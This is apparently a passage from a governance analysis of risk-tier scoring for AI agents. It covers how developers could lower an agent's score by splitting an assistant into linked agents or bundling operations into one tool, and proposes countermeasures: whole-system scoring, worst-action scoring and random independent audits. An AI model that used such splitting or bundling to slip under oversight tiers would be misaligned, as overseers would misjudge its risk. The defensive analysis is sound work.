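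To counter splitting, the firm would apply the whole-system approach to capabilities instead of purposes, scoring two agents as one whenever the first can cause the second to act without a person deciding. The two halves of the assistant would then have a combined score of 15.4 again, or slightly more. The firm would need a map of the connections between its agents, and if most of them are linked, nearly all could merge into one top-tier system. An exception for links that pass only limited information would help. If the sending half could receive only a meeting time from the reading half, the split would actually reduce risk and the lower tier would be fair.

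Bundling several operations into one tool lowers an agent's score when the score counts tools. The cap on the tool score in *Recursive Governance* doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how high the score can go. An assessor could instead count the operations each tool allows, such as reading, editing and sending. That works for a mail connector, which has a short list of functions, but not for a command line, which allows a practically unlimited number of operations. For such tools the assessor would have to score the worst action the agent's account permits. Doing this for every agent would remove the incentive to bundle, but it would also put more agents in the top tier.

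Having someone with no stake in the result reassess a random sample of agents works against all four routes. The business units that set impact scores under *Recursive Governance* do have a stake, and whoever countersigns a score may know only what the unit has told them. If 5% of a company's bottom-tier agents belong in a higher tier, an independent assessor who examined 60 bottom-tier agents would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was misclassified. At four hours per agent, that would take 240 hours, or about six working weeks. The sample should be random because developers who knew which agents the assessor would pick could take care with those and game the rest.
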